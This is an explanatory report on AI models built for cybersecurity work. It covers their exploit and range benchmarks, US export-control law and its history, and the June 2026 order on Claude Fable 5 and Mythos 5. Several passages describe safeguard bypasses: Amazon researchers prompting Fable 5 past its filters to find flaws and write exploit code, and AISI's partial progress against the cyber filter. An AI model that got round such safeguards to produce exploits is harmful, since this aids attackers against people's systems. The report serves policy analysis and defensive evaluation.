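# Cybersecurity AI models built outside the United States and the prospects for export controls

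## Security-focused models, how they are tested and what an export control does

A cybersecurity AI model is a language model, or software containing language models, that people use to find flaws in other software, write code that exploits those flaws, or defend against such attacks. In 2026 US companies built models so good at this work that the US government briefly barred foreigners from using two of them. Developers in China, Japan, Israel, the Gulf and Europe have also built security systems, and some Chinese general-purpose models that anyone can download reach similar scores on some official tests. Governments try to restrict such technology with export controls, which are rules that require a licence to send an item to foreign places or persons, or to give them access to it. A control does little if buyers can get something as good elsewhere. Whether they can is hard to establish,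 because people use the phrase "cyber model" for different things and the usual tests measure different skills.

### Vulnerability, exploit, patch

Suppose a program asks for a user's name and sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the answer, but its programmer forgot to check the length. A 200-byte name then overwrites the adjacent memory. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Most overlong names will crash the program, but an attacker who works out which bytes land where can choose them so that the program runs the attacker's own instructions. A name built this way is an exploit. The patch is a corrected version of the program, in this case with an added line that rejects long names, and it protects only the computers whose owners install it.

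Turning a crash into a working exploit is often the hard part. Operating systems shuffle the addresses at which programs sit in memory, and compilers insert secret values that reveal an overwrite, so an attacker may have to get past several defences one after another. Some flaws never yield more than a crash. For this reason, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI of the public evidence on one US model, separates vulnerability discovery from exploit development. A model can be far ahead in one and ordinary in the other. Defenders also need both, because a working exploit is the best proof that a reported flaw is real and worth fixing first.

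### Four things people call a cyber model

The simplest kind of security-focused model is an ordinary language model, usually a small one, with extra training on security material. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the Spanish company Alias Robotics groups the published models by training method. Some developers continue training a model on text. Foundation-Sec-8B, for example, is a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model, also called its weights) that was trained on about 5.1 billion more tokens, or word fragments, of security writing. Other developers train a model on questions paired with good answers. The newest method lets the model attempt tasks and rewards it whenever a computer can verify success. One 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,000 worked examples and then with rewards, gained higher privileges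 on Linux machines in 95.8% of attempts, within 1.7 percentage points of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 4.6. That result covers only 12 scenarios of a single kind, so it is evidence of one narrow skill. Still, a model of that size runs on one computer, without a company monitoring its use.

A second group consists of frontier models, the most capable general models of their day, that developers offer for security work under restricted access. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and relaxes the safeguards for customers it has vetted. The restricted and default versions differ largely in which requests they accept. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example. When asked for an exploit for a published flaw in a popular web library, the default GPT-5.5 refused, while the same model with trusted access wrote it. When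 then asked to run the exploit against a live target, the trusted-access version refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

Agent systems use software to have one or more models plan, use tools such as debuggers and network scanners, read the results and try again over many steps. Some include an orchestrator, a model trained to divide a task among other models and combine their answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in late 2024 the best software of this kind raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%, though the advantage had since shrunk. The same software can also run different models. Users of the CAI agent framework ran it with 4,187 different model identifiers in fourteen months, by Mayoral-Vilches's count. So you can't tell much about where a model came from by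 knowing where the agent system was built, which matters for any claim that a foreign product replaces an American one.

Finally, a general model may happen to be strong at security. Claude Mythos Preview, which set off most of the 2026 debate, is one example. Its developer, Anthropic, attributes this strength to the model's wider ability to understand and change complex software. Similarly, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra, an unreleased general model, improved so much in internal tests in August that the company could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under its own risk framework. A regulator who listed products sold as cyber models would miss such systems until someone tested them. The categories also overlap, since Mythos Preview is a general model that Anthropic released mainly for security work and only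 to selected users.

### Mythos, Glasswing and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, instead of putting it on general sale, gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software before attackers have equally capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and by then partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The intended users therefore included foreign organisations from early on.

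A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5. Separate AI filters check its requests, and when one detects work on cyberattacks, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber filter, and only Glasswing partners could use it at first. The public product therefore already had the dangerous ability, behind a filter. Anthropic's outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way past that filter, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial. Later in June, the US government ordered both models closed to foreigners.

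OpenAI offered three levels of access. The default GPT-5.5 was for everybody, and GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber was for verified defenders doing ordinary work such as code review and malware analysis. The top level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, appeared on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said the preview was mainly more permissive and not meant to be much more capable. After an update on 22 June, OpenAI described the model as both more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

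Both companies now have newer models. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a first group of approved customers. But most independent measurements and most comparisons with foreign systems cover the models from April to June, so Mythos Preview is the most useful point of comparison.

### What each kind of test can prove

The simplest tests to run, such as CyberMetric, SecQA and CTIBench, consist of multiple-choice questions about security. Mayoral-Vilches describes them as probes of factual recall. A model might have to match a described weakness to its standard category or pick the right definition of an attack. Good answers show that the model has learned the field's vocabulary and standards, but not that it can operate a debugger or recover from a failed attempt, because the tests require neither. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model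 with a modest amount of extra training on security text already scores 93.3% on CyberMetric, so that test hardly separates strong models any more.

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, using 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the patched one. This takes technical skill, but in the example above it gets only as far as the overlong name. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and cites Anthropic's finding that frontier models succeed more than 95% of the time if a crash from any flaw counts. It therefore considers the benchmark essentially saturated. In June the leading US models scored within four points of one another, with GPT-5.5-Cyber at 85.6%, Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.5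 at 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. A rival model with a similar score is competent at this task but could still be far behind on harder ones.

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, starts roughly where CyberGym stops. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw, and must turn these into an exploit that runs code with rights it should not have. To check this, the researchers place a freshly generated secret where only such code can read it, and the model must return the secret. A second AI agent then reviews the record of the attempt to check whether the model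 used the intended flaw or an easier one. The model does not see the patch by default, because the patch would reveal the root cause.

Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120, with a two-hour limit per task, safeguards off and the usual memory defences disabled. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced 15 and GPT-5.4 produced 54. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, with 22 exploits to 12. A successful GPT-5.5 exploit took about 50 minutes and cost about $23 on average. Turning the standard defences back on reduced success a good deal, but not to zero. The raw counts somewhat understate the result, because many of the flaws cannot lead to code execution. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can, which would put Mythos Preview at around 27% of what was achievable.

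Percentages on this test are comparable within a single experiment, but mostly not across publishers or announcements. The paper's count of 120 is about 13% of the whole set, yet OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5, in Neowin's report, was 25.95%, with GPT-5.5-Cyber at 39.5%. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber, its model from August, 32.1%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Cyber's score is lower than its predecessor's more likely because the set-up changed (more time, say, or different defences) than because the model is worse.

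The most demanding test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

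Ranges come closest to a real attack because small mistakes accumulate, so a model that can perform every step separately may still fail partway through the sequence. But they are easier than a real company's network. The attacker starts with access, there are no active defenders, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit, so a model that fails on a smaller budget may only have run out of tokens.

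Some security professionals suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's capabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and found that the April version of the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scepticism arose because some early comparisons had mistakenly used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview.

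Epoch AI thought the case for a leap in finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a great deal of new money for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI suggests that the model's advantage in discovery lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. For a government considering an export control, this indicates that the US lead was best documented in exploit development. A foreign system that only matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws has probably not closed the gap.

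### Export, re-export and deemed export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under Part 734, sending a controlled item out of the United States by any means, including electronically, is an export. A developer that copies its model's weights from Virginia to a data centre in Dubai is therefore exporting them, even if only its own staff have access to the machines there. The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States, because sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export.

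Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt, but a laboratory with engineers on work visas could need licences for its own employees. The rule does not cover compiled software, so whether it applies to model weights depends largely on whether regulators treat them as technology or as software.

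Most people, however, never receive a model's weights. When they use a closed model, they send a request to the developer's computers, which run the model and return text. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing that providing computing capacity over a network is a service and not in itself an export. By that reasoning, a licence requirement for weights does not affect foreign subscribers unless the text they receive contains controlled technology. A government that wants to cut them off has to control access directly, as the US did with its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

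Controls on access and controls on weights have different weaknesses. A control on access can be imposed or lifted within hours, and the developer can see what its customers do. But the developer has to work out who and where its customers are, and the control restricts friendly users as well as hostile ones. Someone can also copy some of the model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts at this, and Fable 5 has a filter against it. Once a copy of the weights is abroad, the developer cannot monitor or recall it, and whoever holds it can train the safeguards away. A control on weights also mostly does not apply to developers who publish them, because Part 734 excludes published technology and software from the regulations, with a few exceptions. The US government has even less control over weights that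 a foreign company publishes.

An export control on an AI model is effective only until developers elsewhere build comparable models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### The foreign availability test

US law has a procedure for deciding whether foreign supply has made an export control ineffective. Under BIS's *Part 768*, foreign availability exists when the Secretary of Commerce determines that an item meets four conditions: it is available-in-fact to a country, comes from a non-US source, is comparable in quality to the controlled item, and is available in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective.

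An item is available-in-fact to a country that produces it or can obtain it from a third country. For a country outside the regulation's list of "controlled" countries, an item ordinarily doesn't count as available if the country could get it only under licence from a government that runs such controls jointly with the United States. Useful evidence of availability includes advertisements, sales receipts, shipping papers and the source country's export law, if that law leaves the item uncontrolled.

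The non-US source is a person outside US jurisdiction. BIS also asks claimants how much the foreign item is based on US technology and what US-controlled parts it contains. Evidence that the technology was developed abroad helps the claim.

Sufficient quantity means enough to defeat the purpose of the control. For a controlled country such as China or Russia, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would not significantly increase its military potential. The suggested evidence (serial production, inventories, spare factory capacity) suits manufactured goods.

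Benchmarks bear most directly on the element of comparable quality. The foreign item must have the characteristics specified in the government's control list and be similar to the controlled item in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the control's purpose. BIS does not require an identical product, and it accepts comparative evaluations by independent laboratories as evidence. But if a control is meant to keep automated exploit-writing from hostile actors, a quiz score or a CyberGym result addresses only part of the comparison.

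The test applies only to controls based on national security, not to those based on foreign policy. Much of its text dates from 1996, and its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. It cites as its authority the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018. It is uncertain how much the test would matter in a dispute over an AI model.

A finding of foreign availability has strong consequences on paper. A company whose licence application is denied has 90 days to claim foreign availability, and anyone may ask at any time for a control to be removed. Once BIS opens an assessment on such a claim, the Secretary has four months to decide. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the Secretary must lift the national security control or approve the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse it or the President issues a National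 Security Override. The override lasts six months and can be extended by up to twelve more. During that time, the US government must negotiate with the supplying countries to end the foreign supply. If the supply continues after the talks, BIS must remove the licence requirement for the destinations the assessment covered.

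## Earlier US export controls on software and AI models

Before 2026, the US government had tried to control exports of encryption software, hacking tools and the weights of advanced AI models. Foreign supply was central to the encryption dispute. US companies complained that their customers could get strong encryption elsewhere, and in 1996 President Clinton responded by ruling that the foreign availability test did not apply to encryption.

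### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the 1980s the State Department had put encryption on the US Munitions List, so exporters needed a licence. Cindy Cohn, a lawyer who later fought the controls in court, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the list also included tanks, surface-to-air missiles and submarines. Few people outside the military minded at first, because few needed strong encryption. That changed once people wanted to send credit card numbers over the internet.

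In practice the government let companies export weak encryption. The usual limit for mass-market software was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. By 1995 a network of ordinary workstations could find the right value in about a week. Each extra bit doubles the work, so nobody could do the same to a 128-bit key. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore released 40-bit and 128-bit versions. But anyone could download the browser, so Netscape could not keep the strong version inside the United States, according to a book published by Packt.

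Phil Zimmermann's free email encryption program, PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), had no weak export version. Copies reached foreign users soon after its release in 1991, and the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into Zimmermann for allegedly violating arms export controls. Zimmermann then published PGP's source code as a printed book, as Franceschi-Bicchierai recounted in the TechCrunch article *From PGP to Mythos* (2026). The government required a licence to export the code on a disk but not in a printed book. An anonymous commenter in the online discussion *PGP released its source code as a book* recalled helping to check scanned pages at a 1997 hackers' gathering in the Netherlands, from which the code went back online outside the United States. By then the government had closed the investigation without charging Zimmermann.

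Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules. In June 1992 he submitted the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle to the State Department, along with papers explaining it, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department told him he needed a licence, and he later sued. In August 1997 a federal judge found that the encryption rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning they made people get permission before speaking. The judge suspended the order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein by two votes to one.

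The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) stood for less than five months, though people often remember it as ending the controls. On 30 September the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before that rehearing took place. The lawsuit surely added to the pressure to do so, but it left no appeals court decision that source code is free to export.

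Meanwhile, programmers abroad were writing strong encryption of their own. Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, describes buying the operating system OpenBSD from Sri Lanka some 25 years ago and receiving a T-shirt with it. The back of the shirt showed the complete source code of OpenBSD's Blowfish encryption, which was written in Germany. Weeraman concludes that the controls restricted only American vendors and their overseas customers. The Blowfish method itself came from an American, Bruce Schneier, who had published it in 1993, so this foreign product depended on American work that anyone could read.

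The government relaxed its encryption controls in stages. On 15 November 1996 Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The department's Bureau of Export Administration carried out the transfer in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which imposed combined national security and foreign policy controls. In his order, Clinton accepted that comparable foreign products might exist but said that American exports could still do harm. He also said that the government could not argue about foreign availability in public or in court without revealing secrets. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign supply but did not have to. A US company therefore had no right to the procedure in Part 768, even if it found many foreign competitors.

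For the next two years, companies could export somewhat stronger 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining controls. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Foreign competition, industry lobbying and the Bernstein case all contributed to the change, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

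### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The second precedent involves software closer to an AI model that writes exploits. In the early 2010s, researchers found that governments in the Middle East were using Western spyware against dissidents. In response, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software to their export control lists in December 2013. About forty countries belong to the arrangement and agree on these lists, which each enforces through its own law.

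The members defined intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's defences, and then to extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. An exploit that gets past modern memory defences fits this definition. The members controlled the products that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

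The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused most of the trouble when BIS published its first draft of a US rule in May 2015, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw can count as such technology. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to explain the attack to the company. Under the deemed export rule, a security firm might also have needed one to explain an attack to its own engineers if they were foreign nationals. The draft required licences for every country except Canada and offered almost no exceptions. BIS also planned to refuse most applications for products that could use zero-day exploits, which target flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

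Researchers feared that people fixing software would have to wait for permission while attackers ignored the rule. BIS received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and never finalized the draft rule. US negotiators returned to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members in 2017 exempted technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

The rule that BIS published in October 2021 is much narrower in practice. It covers items "specially designed" to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software, as well as some tools for monitoring internet traffic, according to Mayer Brown's *BIS Announces New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) pairs this control with a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send the items to most destinations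 without applying for a licence. Exporters mostly cannot use ACE for government customers in a long list of countries, including China and Russia. Private customers in those two countries can receive items under it mainly for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Exporters also cannot use ACE if they have reason to know that somebody will use the item to break into a system without permission.

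Lawyers disagreed with BIS about how generous the exception was. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes ACE as "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of transactions. Both views are defensible, since the exception covers most countries but an exporter has to investigate the customer and the intended use before relying on it. KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reports that BIS revised ACE in May 2022 after public comments. The control remains in force.

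A general model such as Mythos Preview probably falls outside the 2021 rule because Anthropic did not specially design it to produce intrusion software, although the model does this well. GPT-5.5-Cyber is harder to classify because OpenAI adjusted it to accept requests for exploits.

Enforcement varied widely outside the United States, as four examples in *From PGP to Mythos* show. Italy for a time gave Hacking Team, then one of its leading spyware makers, a licence to sell around the world, although the company had already supplied governments that hacked journalists and activists. Israel, home to some of the most active spyware companies, does not belong to Wassenaar but licenses spyware exports under its own law. Intellexa, a sanctioned group of spyware companies, moved operations to countries with lax controls. But the German company FinFisher shut down in 2022, after prosecutors spent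 years investigating whether it sold spyware to Turkey without a licence.

### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in its last full week, the Biden administration published the first US export control on AI model weights. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also set new limits on AI chips. It gave model weights their own entry on the control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The dangers it lists include advanced models' potential to support powerful offensive cyber operations.

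The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of certain AI models to any country. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of China and other countries under US arms embargoes. By default, the bureau would refuse licences to companies headquartered anywhere else, including Israel and the Gulf states. Weights produced abroad also came under US law if the data centre that trained them used controlled American chips.

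BIS avoided two of the problems that had defeated the earlier rules. It exempted regular employees of US and allied companies from the deemed export requirement, so a laboratory did not need a licence for each foreign engineer. It also exempted published weights, in keeping with Part 734's exclusion for published technology. A developer could put a model on the internet for anyone to download, including the Chinese military, but needed a licence to send the same weights privately to a customer in Dubai. A rule against publishing would have risked another case like Bernstein. BIS's conditions for approved data centres abroad also left customers free to use models over a network.

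The threshold for control rose with the best published model. BIS would not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on an average of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be free to export, even though it was above the original threshold. Developers could make this comparison themselves or ask BIS to confirm it. The rule did not require the published model to be American, so a Chinese company could have freed US models from control by releasing a good enough model of its own.

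This provision served much of the purpose of the foreign availability test without the months of assessment or the presidential override. But it compared models by average performance, which is the wrong measure for cybersecurity. A closed model could drop out of the control because a published model matched it on average, even if the published model was far worse at writing exploits. The compute threshold also missed small models with narrow training, which never come near it. The 4-billion-parameter model that nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at gaining privileges on Linux machines would have been well below the threshold.

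The control was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The Commerce Department therefore had no working control-list entry for model weights when it moved against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and it relied instead on a letter to one company.

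### Does this history show that cyber export controls fail?

The full headline of Franceschi-Bicchierai's article, published a week after that letter, calls the episodes "export controls that didn't stop anyone". That overstates the evidence in the article, which describes the record as "middling at best" and counts FinFisher's closure as a win.

Encryption is the strongest evidence that export controls fail to keep software from determined foreigners, who could get strong encryption throughout the 1990s from PGP or from programmers outside the United States. The spyware record is harder to interpret. Journalists and researchers find out about spyware when a government misuses it, but they have no victim's phone to examine when a licence is refused or a company never attempts a sale. The known cases therefore overrepresent failures, by an unknown amount. The 2025 control on AI model weights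 never took effect, so it provides no evidence either way.

Licensing also helps prosecutors. German investigators could build a case against FinFisher by looking for an export without a licence, without having to prove who had hacked a particular phone in Turkey. This works only on sellers who stay within prosecutors' reach, as Intellexa's moves show, but moving is expensive and some customers will not buy from a company under sanctions.

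The encryption controls also arguably succeeded for a while. Most people use whatever encryption their software provides, and for several years the standard export browser gave foreigners 40-bit keys. If the aim was to keep ordinary foreign traffic readable for US intelligence, delaying stronger encryption by a few years was useful. The controls also did lasting harm to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

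It is uncertain how much delay the controls caused. On the cr.yp.to blog (2024), Bernstein criticised a talk for suggesting that internet commerce would not have been possible without the 1999 liberalisation, and asked what Amazon's growth before and after that year had to do with encryption rules. If he is right, the controls did less economic damage than their opponents often say.

This kind of delay is less useful for a model that writes exploits. An intelligence agency benefits when millions of people use weak encryption, even if a few thousand use PGP. But one capable criminal group or foreign agency can do great harm with exploits while everyone else obeys the rule, and the encryption controls never stopped such users.

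The better reason to expect a different result is that users of a closed model never receive a copy. Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP from its users, even under a court order. When Commerce sent its letter in June 2026, Anthropic cut off access, within about 90 minutes by some accounts. The letter had an effect that no encryption or spyware control ever had, because the government "effectively withdrew a technology globally", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

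Reddie (2026) argues nearly the reverse in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, that controlling access to a model in the cloud may be harder than controlling software. To decide who may use a model and for what, the developer must monitor customers, judge their intentions and step in when something looks wrong. This is harder than cutting off everyone's access. Anthropic could shut out every foreigner quickly only by shutting out Americans too. A government can therefore shut off a hosted model more easily than it can recall a program, but it cannot easily block only the people it wants to exclude. The US government can no more control weights that a foreign developer publishes than it could control the spread of PGP.

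## The US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It withdrew the order on 30 June. The US government had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model, so those 18 days are the best available evidence of how such a control works in practice.

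### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to suspend exports of the models to every destination and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

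Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), customers kept access to its other models. Project Glasswing partners who already had Mythos Preview, the April model, should therefore have kept access to it.

Anthropic's technical staff and government officials met almost daily over the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline. He also reserved the right to change the terms again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.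 Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He announced on X that exports and deemed exports of both models no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### The legal basis and why Americans lost access

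Lutnick sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without a public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies supplying particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter was far broader. It covered every foreign person worldwide and applied to products that had needed no licence until then.

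Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS can require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

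Neither the regulation nor the statute fits the order well. The regulation covers a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to Canada and Japan. The statute provides for interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

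The order required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The last requirement came from the deemed export rule and covered Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

The deemed export requirement is the main reason a rule about foreigners also shut out Americans. Anthropic could have blocked most users abroad by their internet addresses, but it could not tell from an address that a student in Boston was Canadian. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no time to build one. Reddie notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it gave American customers a reason to complain. The 26 June exemption avoided the problem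 by listing organisations and covering their foreign employees, so no one had to check each user's nationality.

Commerce probably did not have the authority to do this. A deemed export is a release of technology or source code, and Fable 5's users receive only answers. BIS had followed its 2009 opinion on cloud computing with similar ones in 2011 and 2014, and all three were still on its website. As the Harvard Law Review points out, BIS also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill's supporters evidently thought BIS lacked this power.

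Commerce could answer that access amounts to release because rivals can copy some of a model's ability by distillation. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because programmers can likewise reconstruct source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover compiled programs. The argument could also weaken the order on Fable 5. If giving people access releases a model, Anthropic arguably published Fable 5 by opening it to the public, and the regulations mostly exclude published software. That exclusion wouldn't cover Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

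*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's output might fit that definition if it helps someone attack a computer. That argument would justify controlling particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, a factual point the two sides disputed.

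Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. A court might have resolved some of these questions, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

### The disputed cause

The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to administration officials himself. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

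Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. It objected that if regulators recalled every model with such a narrow flaw, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because no company can yet make safeguards that nobody can get past. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

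Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had left out. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

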